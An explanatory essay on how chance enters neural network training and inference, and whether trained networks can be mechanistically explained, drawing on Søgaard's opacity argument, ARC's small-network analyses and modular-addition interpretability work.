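# Explaining neural networks trained by a random process when their mechanism is not fully known

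## How chance enters the training of a neural network, and what an explanation of one can be

Image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots run on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers start with random weights and let a computer adjust them in small steps, using examples that arrive in random order. The resulting network often works very well, but its makers usually cannot say how. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) distinguishes the training procedure, which is transparent enough that students in a first course program it themselves, from the trained network, which is opaque because a person can look up any single weight but cannot take in all of them and what they jointly do.

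Neural networks are trained by a random process, and their mechanism is not fully known. Whether the randomness makes them hard to explain depends on where chance enters the training and on what the person asking for an explanation wants to know.

### A function fixed by its weights

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. The outputs of some neurons are the inputs of others. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the architecture (how many neurons there are, how they connect and which activation function they use) as defining a family of functions. Each setting of the weights specifies one function in that family.

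Training is a search through that family. It needs a loss, meaning a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers, and a way of lowering it. The usual way is gradient descent. The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little, and each weight then moves a little in the opposite direction:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, g_i$$

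Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is weight $i$ after $n$ steps, $g_i$ is its entry in the gradient, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, a small number the engineers choose beforehand.

A toy network has a single weight, $w$, and multiplies its input by $w$. The weight starts at 1, and the first training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6. The network outputs 2, so the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to the weight is −2 × 2 × (6 − 2) = −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6, and the squared error falls to 5.76.

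A second example, with input 1 and answer 1, pulls the weight back from 1.8 to 1.72. If it had come first, it would have changed nothing, because a weight of 1 already gives the right answer, and the other example would then have moved the weight to 1.8. The same data and starting point therefore produce different networks depending on the order of the examples. Repeating the pair many times would settle the weight at about 2.6 in one order and 2.7 in the other, a negligible difference. In a real network the gap can grow, because each weight's gradient depends on the current values of all the other weights. A difference in one weight therefore changes the next update to the rest, which Stein and Raidl call feedback.

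### Where chance gets in

Chance enters training through the starting weights, which a program draws from a probability distribution, often a bell curve whose width depends on how many inputs a layer has. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) also lists the other sources. The program shuffles the training data and computes each gradient on a small batch of examples, which only estimates the gradient over the whole set. In image training, it may also alter each picture at random. Some training methods use dropout, which sets randomly selected neurons' outputs to zero at each step. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) likens dropout to training many differently built networks in parallel. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

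All of these draws come from a random number generator, and the random seed, the number that starts it, determines every one of them. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) held the seeds for starting weights, data order and image alterations constant and got the same network every time. When all three varied, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.33% over thousands of runs with a single pass through the data. Varying only one of the three reduced the variance by just 25 to 40%, so any one source of chance is enough to make runs differ.

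Rounding is different because no seed controls it. Computers keep a limited number of digits. In an example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a machine that keeps three digits rounds the sum of 1230 and 23.4 to 1250. Because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Graphics processors, the parallel chips on which most training runs, split long sums among many units. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that chip models differ in how they split the work, and that delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of operations.

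Summers and Dinneen saw a difference of 0.003% in the output of one such operation. They could switch the effect off, which reduced speed by about 15%, but they could not control it with a seed. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) removed every other source of randomness and found that repeated runs agreed on every prediction on a conventional processor, but still disagreed on some predictions on parallel hardware. Fixing the seeds therefore produces the same network only if the arithmetic is also repeatable.

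Training often amplifies differences this small. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have the same effect as redrawing all the weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny disturbances during an early "chaotic" phase reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this effect fades quickly as training continues.

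In language models, the timing looks less regular. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 76.8 million weights for 5,000 steps. They copied it at step 2,000, nudged the copy's weights by 10⁻⁵, and continued training both versions on the same batches. After 200 more steps, 35.7% of their top predictions differed, although the loss had barely moved. On 200 questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed, but accuracy stayed at exactly 56.0% because the gains and losses cancelled. The same nudge at step 4,000 changed none of those answers. In two further runs, the sensitive point came at steps 1,500 and 3,500, and the effect at step 3,500 was much weaker. For a model with about 1.5 billion weights, only about 2% of top predictions differed between the original and its nudged copies. The 35.7% figure comes from a small model nudged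 at a sensitive point in training, but it does show that many individual predictions can change while average performance stays steady.

### Chance when a finished model answers

Language models add a second kind of chance, which enters after training, when they generate text. Given a prompt, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software then draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. When a chatbot gives two different answers to the same question, the difference comes mostly from this draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. As Havlík notes, a trained network with fixed weights is in theory deterministic, giving the same output for the same input.

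In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next one, 992 went on to "Queens, New York" and eight to "New York City". The cause was again rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. A user's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic to keep the order the same, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new arithmetic was slower. In a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42, even after some tuning. Variation among a model's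 answers is therefore not evidence that the network itself is random.

### Four questions and four kinds of account

"Why did it do that?" can be a request for several different things. With the Feynman answers as the example, a person might be asking:

- why this output: why did "Queens" follow this prompt?
- why this model has this tendency: why does it put birthplaces in short biographies at all?
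- why this recipe yields such models: would nearly any network from the same training do likewise?
- why this run differed from its siblings, the runs that share its recipe and differ only by chance.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight language models trained by the same ordinary recipe, with only the starting weights and the data order differing. Five ended with a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Explaining why the recipe usually works may not help explain what went wrong in the run that ended at 39.5, or vice versa. A short survey in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) suggests that this pattern is not limited to one laboratory, since repeated training of language models has shown broadly stable dynamics with identifiable outlier runs.

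Philosophers have already made some of these distinctions. Stein and Raidl separate prediction opacity, which is not knowing what patterns the trained function encodes, from learning opacity, which is not knowing how the weights developed. Anders Søgaard makes a similar distinction between inference-opacity and training-opacity.

Explanations also differ in kind. A *mechanistic account* describes a network's internal parts, what each does and how they produce the behaviour together. For example, a mechanistic account of why a toilet cistern stops filling is that the float rises with the water and pushes a lever that shuts the valve.

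A *behavioural account* describes how outputs change with inputs, without looking inside. A driver who has worked out that the car stalls only on cold mornings with the heater on has such an account, and may need nothing more. Its weakness is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, report that GPT-3, an early large language model, did about as well as nine-year-olds on classic tests of whether one can tell what another person falsely believes. Minor changes to the stories used in the tests then sharply lowered language models' scores. The good scores therefore probably did not come from the mechanism that produces them in children.

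A *statistical account* uses probabilities over many runs, prompts or outputs. For example, an insurer can explain a costly January by the higher chance of a crash on icy roads, but this doesn't explain why a particular driver skidded. A *training-history account* traces a behaviour to the training data, rewards or events that produced it. For example, a dog might sit at every kerb because a previous owner gave it a biscuit each time it did.

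These kinds of explanation do not match the questions one to one. Someone who wants to know why a model mentions birthplaces could reasonably accept an explanation based on the parts of the model that produce this behavior or one based on the biographies it was trained on, and might well want both.

### What a full mechanistic account would have to contain

Of the four, the mechanistic account promises the most, but we do not yet have a complete one for large networks. Millière and Buckner take their definition from the philosophers of science Machamer and others (2000). A mechanistic explanation identifies the component parts with their properties and capacities, the activities through which the parts act on one another, and the organisation by which the parts and activities together produce the phenomenon. Opening the case of a mechanical clock reveals its parts (springs and gears), their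 activities (unwinding and turning), and their organisation (the way the gears mesh).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight of a neural network exactly, can compute its output for any input, and can alter any internal value, yet still do not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: what a computation is for, what algorithm carries it out, and what physically implements the algorithm. People know essentially everything about neural networks at the level of implementation, and the gap in their knowledge is at the other two levels. Writing out the billions of multiplications would, in Millière and Buckner's terms, merely re-describe what needs explaining.

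To give a full account, researchers would therefore have to identify the right parts, which may not be single neurons or weights. They would have to describe what each part does, and support this by changing the part and checking that the network's behaviour changes as predicted. They would also have to show how the parts together turn inputs into outputs, for all the inputs the account is meant to cover.

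Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the intermediate steps of a full mechanistic explanation to match the network's own, which they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation that only reproduces the network's outputs has what they call behavioural faithfulness. For example, two pocket calculators may both give 56 for 7 × 8, one by repeated addition and the other from a stored table. The explanation "it adds repeatedly" predicts the answers of both calculators but describes how only one of them works.

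Researchers disagree about how close anyone is to this. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help AI safety within 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the research company Goodfire, that people can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of weights. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, researchers would still need to work out how the neurons are organised.

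### The worry about chance

If someone finished such an account for a large model, it would show how the model's weights lead to a particular answer. But the weights themselves depend on the output of a random number generator, a shuffle of the data and perhaps the order in which a chip added some numbers. If any of these had been different, training would have produced a different network, possibly one that failed. The worry is that what chance produced has no reason behind it, so a person who explains such a network would be reading meaning into an accident, like someone who sees a face in a cloud.

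Some philosophical papers lean toward this view. Havlík writes of "creation without understanding" and calls the unexpected abilities of large networks "brute empirical facts", which observers can record but cannot derive from the behaviour of single neurons. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, since sensitivity to starting weights and to data is part of how networks learn. But these are limits on what people can derive or foresee, while the worry about chance is the more radical one that there is no reason to find.

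## A thought experiment: the same network reached by training and by chance

In the most extreme case of the worry about chance, every weight in a network would be accidental. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) describes such a network, B, alongside a trained network, A. Network A starts from random weights and reaches its final weights through training. Network B is never trained. A program draws its weights at random, as at the start of any training run, and each happens to equal the corresponding final weight in A.

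Training took the toy network's single weight to 1.72, which a lucky draw could have given at once. With more weights the coincidence soon becomes absurd. If each weight could take only 256 values, all equally probable, ten weights would all match about once in 10²⁴ draws. But the argument needs only that it could happen. Written out, it runs:

1. How hard it is to explain a network's outputs by inspecting it depends on what there is to inspect, namely the weights and how the network combines them.
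2. A and B do not differ in these respects.
3. Their outputs are therefore equally hard to explain.
4. A has a training history and B has none.
5. So the training history cannot be what makes A's outputs hard to explain.

The worry about chance involves confusing why a network has its weights with how those weights produce its answers. Nobody can give a reason why B has its weights, but they still determine its answers, and someone with enough patience could work out how. Chance set all of B's weights, whereas in A it supplied only the starting point and the order of the data. If chance does not rule out a mechanistic account of B, it can hardly rule out one of A.

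In Søgaard's terms, a network is inference-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives the output it does for a given input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say, on inspection, how the training data led to its weights. Similarly, a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis either by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients who had cancer. B has no explanation of the second kind, because its weights did not come from training data.

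### Adding one property at a time

If training history does not make outputs hard to explain, some other property must, and Søgaard considers five that most modern networks share. Søgaard tests each one by adding it to a model that people can already read and asking whether the model becomes opaque. Removing one property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because another could keep the network opaque.

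Two kinds of readable model serve for this. A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules, such as "if the object is red, answer 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box; if it is blue, do the reverse". A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature goes with each answer in the training data, for instance how often "good" occurs in positive reviews, and combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent. People can work out small versions of both by hand. The results of the test were:

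| Property | What happens to a readable model that has it | Outputs become opaque? | Training becomes opaque? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size: very many weights | Nobody can follow a tree with a million nested rules | Yes | No |
| Continuity: values vary smoothly | Small naive Bayes classifiers have it and stay readable | No | No |
| Nonlinearity: outputs are not simply proportional to inputs | Small decision trees have it, and so do simple tax systems with thresholds | No | No |
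| Instrumentality: inner quantities have no meaning fixed in advance | A tree can use a compound quantity, such as mass computed from volume and density, and stay readable | No | No |
| Incrementality: training on small batches, one after another | The final model can depend on the order of the batches | No | Yes |

A classifier's decisions become gradually harder to explain as its inputs grow. If it labels a 50-word film review positive, we can explain that four favourable words outweighed two unfavourable ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words becomes too long for anyone to hold in mind, even though the method is the same. It is still clear where the classifier's numbers came from, because each one is a simple count from the data.

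Incremental training can make it impossible to tell from a network's weights how they were reached. In the toy network, the final weight depended on which example came first, so a person who sees only that weight cannot tell what led to it. Søgaard holds that even a network with two weights is training-opaque for this reason. Learning in steps causes this problem only when the result depends on the order of the examples. An algorithm called ID5R builds a decision tree from one example at a time but produces the same tree whatever the order, and Søgaard does not count it as opaque.

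The practical upshot is that explaining a large network means shrinking it. Cutting 19 of every 20 weights, which some networks survive with little loss of performance, is nowhere near enough, since a network of a million weights would still have 50,000. Søgaard writes the task as a trade-off:

$$\min_{\theta^a} \; \sum_{i} \ell(y_i^a, y_i^o) + \lambda \, \lVert \theta^a \rVert_0$$

The sum measures how much the outputs $y^a$ of a small stand-in model differ from the outputs $y^o$ of the original. The last term counts the stand-in's nonzero weights $\theta^a$, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer nonzero weights. The formula captures only what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, since a stand-in could score well using a different mechanism from the original's.

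### Whether history still counts as evidence

The argument about A and B is valid, but it is persuasive largely because the definition includes the words "upon inspection". Researchers who inspect a network's weights normally also know what it learned from, and they use this knowledge to decide what to look for.

A page of French produced by a random typewriter is as readable as the same page written by a novelist, but nobody who believed it was random would try to read it as French. Similarly, someone who knows that A learned from chess games has a reason to look inside it for something that tracks the king's position, and without that history nobody would have a reason to start there. If the search succeeds, the finding also holds for B, because the two networks are identical.

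Testing can recover some of this evidence. Once tests show that B plays good chess, it makes sense to look for a king-tracker in B too, although a person told that such a network came from a random draw should probably doubt that story first. Testing recovers less when a behaviour is rare. If A responds strangely to one prompt in a million, the odd training examples that caused this may be easy to find in the records. B would respond just as strangely, but it has no training records to search. A network's history can therefore be a very good guide to how it computes its outputs, even though the history plays no part in the computation.

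However, this guidance is specific to one training run. Søgaard points out that methods for tracing a prediction to particular training examples give different results for two networks trained on the same data in the same order if their starting weights differ. An example changes the weights only to the extent that the network gets it wrong, and that depends on the network's state at the time.

Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people, because engineers can store a network's training data in order and print out every calculation behind an answer. Søgaard contrasts this with an imagined doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in another man with bushy eyebrows, she may not know whether the eyebrows swayed her, and may no longer remember the earlier patients.

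### What a part is for

The question "What is this part for?" is harder to answer for B. In biology, saying that a heart is for pumping blood can mean that pumping blood is how it helps keep the animal alive, or that hearts exist because they pumped blood in the animal's ancestors. An exact copy of a heart that formed by accident would have a function in the first sense but not the second.

For example, *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a small network trained to read ten numbers in turn and report the position of the second largest. The network has 16 inner neurons. After each number, neuron 2 holds approximately the largest of the earlier numbers, or zero if they were all negative. Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it does not. It is natural to say that neuron 4 is for detecting new maximums, and if "for"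 refers to what the neuron contributes, this would be just as true in a copy of the network produced by chance.

The chance copy, B, has no standard of error of its own, because it was never trained. The trained network answers correctly 95.3% of the time, and its other answers are mistakes by the standard that training applied to it. In B, the same answers would be mistakes only for a user who wanted the second-largest number. This difference matters little to someone who wants to know how the network works. It matters more to someone asking whether a network is doing what its makers trained it to do, because that question has no meaning for B.

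Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, reject the idea that networks are black boxes, arguing that people know their mechanism and purpose because people designed and built them. This is right about the architecture and the purpose of the network as a whole. But the designers of ARC's network did not decide that neuron 4 should detect new records. Researchers had to discover afterwards that it does, and they have no such description for most of the other neurons.

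### Whether small networks are always readable

The same network is a good test of Søgaard's "bold empirical hypothesis", proposed without proof, that no small model is inference-opaque. Søgaard considers five properties one at a time, and an obvious objection is that they might be harmless alone but harmful together. Søgaard replies that many networks lack one or more of the five, and that some other methods combine several of them and still count as readable when small. Søgaard proposed the hypothesis because no example in the literature was both small and inference-opaque. ARC's networks have only 8 to 1,408 weights, and they combine all four properties other than size.

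In the smallest case that ARC describes in detail, a network with ten weights picks the smaller of two numbers, and gets it wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's explanation begins with the difference between the network's two output scores, whose sign decides the answer. Draw all possible pairs of inputs as points on a plane. The plane then divides into six wedges, and in each of them the difference has the form

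$$\Delta(x_0, x_1) = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

with both coefficients positive. In four of the wedges, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one, which it is. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be exactly equal for a perfect result, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This leaves thin slivers of the plane where the network answers wrongly. Their share of the total comes to about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured error rate.

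ARC has a strict standard for fully understanding a network. The explanation should make it possible to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples, and should leave no more coincidence unexplained than training had to produce. ARC measures coincidence in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. For the ten-weight network, the total is about 40 bits, of which 22 come from the two pairs of nearly equal coefficients. ARC thinks training plausibly had to produce about 40 bits too.

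The largest network that ARC believed it more or less understood by this standard has 32 weights. In January 2026, ARC reported that it had put substantial effort into understanding the 16-neuron network, which has 432 weights, and had failed. It could describe five of the neurons, but most of the other eleven connect densely to one another, and the small errors in each approximate description add up.

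Søgaard's definition is less demanding, since experts need only be able to say why, in general, an input leads to an output. But an account that doesn't explain most of the neurons has large gaps by that standard too. A network with 432 weights seems small, since the numbers would fit on a page or two and a naive Bayes classifier with 432 probabilities is easy to read word by word. Defining "small" as "small enough to read" would exclude this network, but it would also make the hypothesis true by definition.

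A network that ARC's researchers built by hand for the same task is even harder to reconcile with the idea that size is what matters. It has 22 inner neurons, which gives it room for 726 weights by the formula for this design, and it is 99% accurate. It is larger and more accurate than the trained network, yet far easier to understand. Søgaard concedes in a footnote that weights interact more in some architectures than in others, and this seems more important here than the number of weights. Size may well be enough to make a network unreadable, as the test suggests, but other things may do so too.

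*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributes the difficulty to the subject matter instead. It argues that any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 does would have to encode an understanding of almost everything people write about, so it would be hard to read however it was built. This is plausible for language models, but it does not explain ARC's network, whose subject matter takes one sentence to state. That network is messy because of the particular solution that training found. This is consistent with the thought experiment, which shows only that a network's history adds nothing once its weights are given. The way people produce a network still affects how likely it is to be readable.

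### Training as a complex system

Training-opacity seems easier to remove, at least in principle, because engineers can keep the record that Søgaard finds missing, though that record would be enormous. For $m$ batches and $n$ weights, Søgaard estimates at least $m \times n^2$ interactions to summarise, or 10¹⁸ for a million of each. Stein and Raidl argue that the problem would remain even with perfect access. They treat training as a complex dynamical system, comparable to the weather or an animal population, in which the weights are the state, the learning algorithm is the law of motion and the training data are the environment.

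A standard example of how such systems behave is the logistic map, a formula that biologists have used for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

$$x_{n+1} = r x_n (1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the population in generation $n$ as a share of the maximum, and $r$ is the growth rate. When $r$ is 4, a population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.53049 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.99577. The first generation brings the two closer together, to 0.9996 and 0.9984, but the second takes them to about 0.0016 and 0.0064, so one is about four times the other.

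In weather forecasting, this sensitivity is a measurement problem, since nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere. But machine-learning researchers know every starting weight exactly, and their program completely and correctly describes what will happen. According to Stein and Raidl, they lack *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to roughly predict how a training run will go without running it, and to steer it accordingly.

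They attribute more of the sensitivity to the *initialization strategy*, the probability distribution from which a program draws the starting weights, than to the exact weights, although the logistic map suggests the exact weights would matter more. In an experiment by He and others (2015), a network trained successfully with one bell curve and failed to learn with another that differed in a single parameter. Glorot and Bengio (2010) found that, for one type of activation function, a similar change could shift the test error by up to 12%. Changes to the data can have equally unpredictable effects. Koh and Liang (2017) altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the retrained network's predictions changed on 16 of 30 test images.

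The exact starting values seem to influence which of many good networks a training run reaches, while their distribution influences whether it reaches a good one at all. Kwok and colleagues changed a single starting weight in an image classifier, then trained the original and the altered copy in exactly the same way. Both performed well. But when the researchers gradually blended the weights of one trained network into those of the other, the loss rose steeply in between, so the two had settled in different valleys of the loss landscape. Reordering the neurons to make the networks match did not remove this rise in loss, which suggests that the networks computed different things.

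The comparison with the logistic map also has limits. At $r = 4$ the map is as sensitive at step 1,000 as at step 1, but the sensitivity Kwok and colleagues measured had already fallen a good deal after 0.5% of training. The distance between the two networks also did not grow exponentially, whereas it would in a simple chaotic system.

Stein and Raidl think some of the opacity may be irreducible, but they leave open one possibility, which is finding a coarser level of description at which training becomes simpler.

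### A short rule and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) take nearly the opposite view of training in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They consider it the part people understand best. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights.

Lillicrap and Kording think the difference matters because understanding requires compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No short list of rules is enough to play Go at a high level, despite centuries of instructional books. Much of the information a network needs to recognise everyday things can't be reduced to a few rules either. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and one in a famous song is red. These facts don't follow from anything simpler,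 so the network's weights have to store them. Lillicrap and Kording report that attempts to compress networks for a standard image-recognition task stalled at around 100,000 numbers, and people could not understand even those.

Lillicrap and Kording use "understanding training" to mean knowing the rule that training follows, while Stein and Raidl use it to mean knowing the path that training takes. In the logistic map, for example, the rule fits on one line and anyone can follow it, but they still have to calculate each step to find out where a starting value of 0.51 leads. Knowing the training rule is very useful in practice because engineers can change it to build a network for a new task, which they can't do with only a list of finished weights. But it doesn't explain why this run came out as it did.

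*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, by Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues (2026), argues that researchers can understand much more than the rule. The paper accepts that tracking individual weights in a practical network is all but hopeless, but it attributes this to complexity rather than opacity, since researchers can measure everything about training. It points out that physics has often dealt with complexity by describing aggregates. For example, the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas obey a simple law, even though nobody tracks each molecule.

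In the logistic map, if we know a population's starting size to only a few digits, we can't in practice predict its size after a thousand generations. But we can calculate exactly the long-run share of generations it spends in any size range. For almost any starting size, it will spend about 20% of generations below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9 and only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55.

Training has regularities of this kind. The best known are scaling laws, by which the loss of a family of networks falls in a predictable way as the number of weights, the amount of data or the computing power grows. Another concerns the steepness of the valley through which the weights move. Suppose that the loss near its lowest point $w^*$ has curvature $\lambda$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\epsilon$ then changes the distance from that point as follows:

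$$w^{(n+1)} - w^* = (1 - \epsilon \lambda)\,(w^{(n)} - w^*)$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\epsilon$, the factor in brackets is below −1, and every step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. In the toy network, with a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 40. The example with input 2 has a curvature of 8, well below the limit. An example with input 5 would have a curvature of 50, and each step would multiply the error by −1.5. In real networks that train on all their data at every step, the greatest curvature typically climbs until it is close to $2/\epsilon$ and then stays there, an effect known as the *edge of stability*. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can largely explain why it stays there: the overshooting pushes the weights towards regions of lower curvature. It is still unclear why the curvature climbs in realistic networks.

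Theory has also made some progress on what Stein and Raidl find unpredictable. A neuron that adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a random weight of typical size $s$, gets a total of typical size $s\sqrt{n}$. The starting weights should therefore shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep signals from exploding or dying out as networks get wider. Later work shows how to set up a network so that the best learning rate hardly changes with its width. Engineers can then find a good learning rate on a small network and use it on a large one. This looks like pragmatic understanding, and it is a reason to take "irreducible" as a statement about single training paths, not about training as a whole.

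Lillicrap and Kording had already questioned the comparison with gases. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep no memory of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They were writing about brains, but trained neurons are not interchangeable either. Their objection applies to explaining what a network knows, but not to the laws that Simon and colleagues describe, which concern loss, curvature and learning rates. Scaling laws do not cover what a network knows about balloons, for example, and Simon and colleagues accept that their theory would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning. They leave those questions to researchers who study the internal parts of networks, and hope to help them by explaining how the parts form during training, much as evolution helps to explain anatomy.

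Their case is partly a forecast, since nobody can yet calculate from first principles how fast loss will fall as networks grow, and most measurable quantities in a network do not seem to follow any simple law. They also cite evidence that networks from different random starts come to represent their data in similar ways, which would make a general theory much easier to develop. However, the degree of similarity depends on the measure used, and some of these networks differ in what they can do. Parts of a statistical account of training already exist, and they work because they ignore the details that chance decides.

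### Systems that grow

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, doubts that any of this will lead to complete explanations. In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he describes neural networks as *emergent orders*, a term from the economist Friedrich Hayek's work on markets for orders that arise from what people do without anyone designing them. Evolution and markets select what works from a vast number of possibilities, and the result need not make sense to people. Ball thinks that networks grow in the same way, and that regulators who demand perfect explanations of them will be disappointed.

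Ball draws on the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if nobody can predict its result with less work than running it takes. Wolfram suspects that machine learning succeeds because it can use such processes, and that restricting it to understandable ones would make it much less powerful. Ball also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who has suggested that much of what networks represent may be too rare for researchers ever to detect, like dark matter in astronomy.

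These are reasons to expect gaps, but they do not show that a given network has no explanation. Sensitivity to small changes is not the same as irreducibility, to begin with. The logistic map at $r = 4$ is as chaotic as one could wish, and yet a formula leads straight to any generation:

$$x_n = \sin^2\!\left(2^n \arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

Anyone who has a finished network's weights can run it and see what it does, so prediction is not the main difficulty. People want a shorter description of how the network works, and whether one exists has to be settled separately for each network. One does exist for ARC's network with ten weights. Ball expects engineers to make large models fairly predictable, perhaps very predictable, and objects only to the demand for perfection.

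His argument also has little to do with randomness. A training run with a fixed seed and repeatable arithmetic involves no chance once it has begun, but the resulting network still grows without anyone designing its parts.

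## Small networks trained on modular addition

Researchers have come closest to a full mechanistic account with small networks trained on modular addition, which works like arithmetic on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the hours start again after 12. To add two numbers modulo $n$, you divide their sum by $n$ and keep the remainder. Modulo 59, for example, 40 + 30 is 11, because 70 is 59 + 11.

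The network receives each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 30 comes after 29. Addition modulo 59 has only 3,481 possible input pairs, so researchers can check the network's answer to every one. Training takes so little compute that they can repeat it thousands of times with different seeds.

### Adding with waves

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds modulo 113. The network was a transformer, the design language models use, but with a single layer. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

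The network places the numbers around circles. Each circle has a frequency $k$, the number of full turns needed to place all $n$ numbers in order, so the number $a$ sits $ka/n$ of a turn from the start. With modulus 59 and frequency 15, the number 40 sits at 600/59 turns, which is 10/59 of a turn after dropping the whole turns, and 30 sits at 37/59. Adding the two angles gives 47/59 of a turn, which is the position of 11, the sum of 40 and 30 modulo 59.

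Inside the network, a place on the circle is a pair of values, the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/n$. Each of these traces a wave as $a$ runs through the numbers. To add the angles $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, the network combines their waves according to a school identity (and a matching one for the sine):

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

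It then scores every possible answer $c$ by how close it sits to the combined angle:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The network needs several frequencies because one wave cannot clearly separate the right answer from the others. A wave of frequency 15 peaks every 59/15, or about 3.93, numbers. If it peaks at 11, it is almost as high at 7 and 15. The table shows the scores for 40 + 30 with three frequencies that a real network used, all set to the same strength for simplicity.

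| Possible answer | Frequency 3 | Frequency 15 | Frequency 17 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 12 | 0.949 | −0.027 | −0.237 | 0.685 |
| 15 | 0.289 | 0.994 | 0.575 | 1.858 |
| 19 | −0.833 | 0.977 | −0.339 | −0.195 |
| 31 | 0.994 | 0.862 | 0.080 | 1.936 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 31 does. The three waves all peak together only at 11, and elsewhere they partly cancel.

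The network that added modulo 113 used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Five waves at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores across all 1.4 million combinations of question and possible answer. Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss considerably, whereas removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple wave formulas did not change accuracy.

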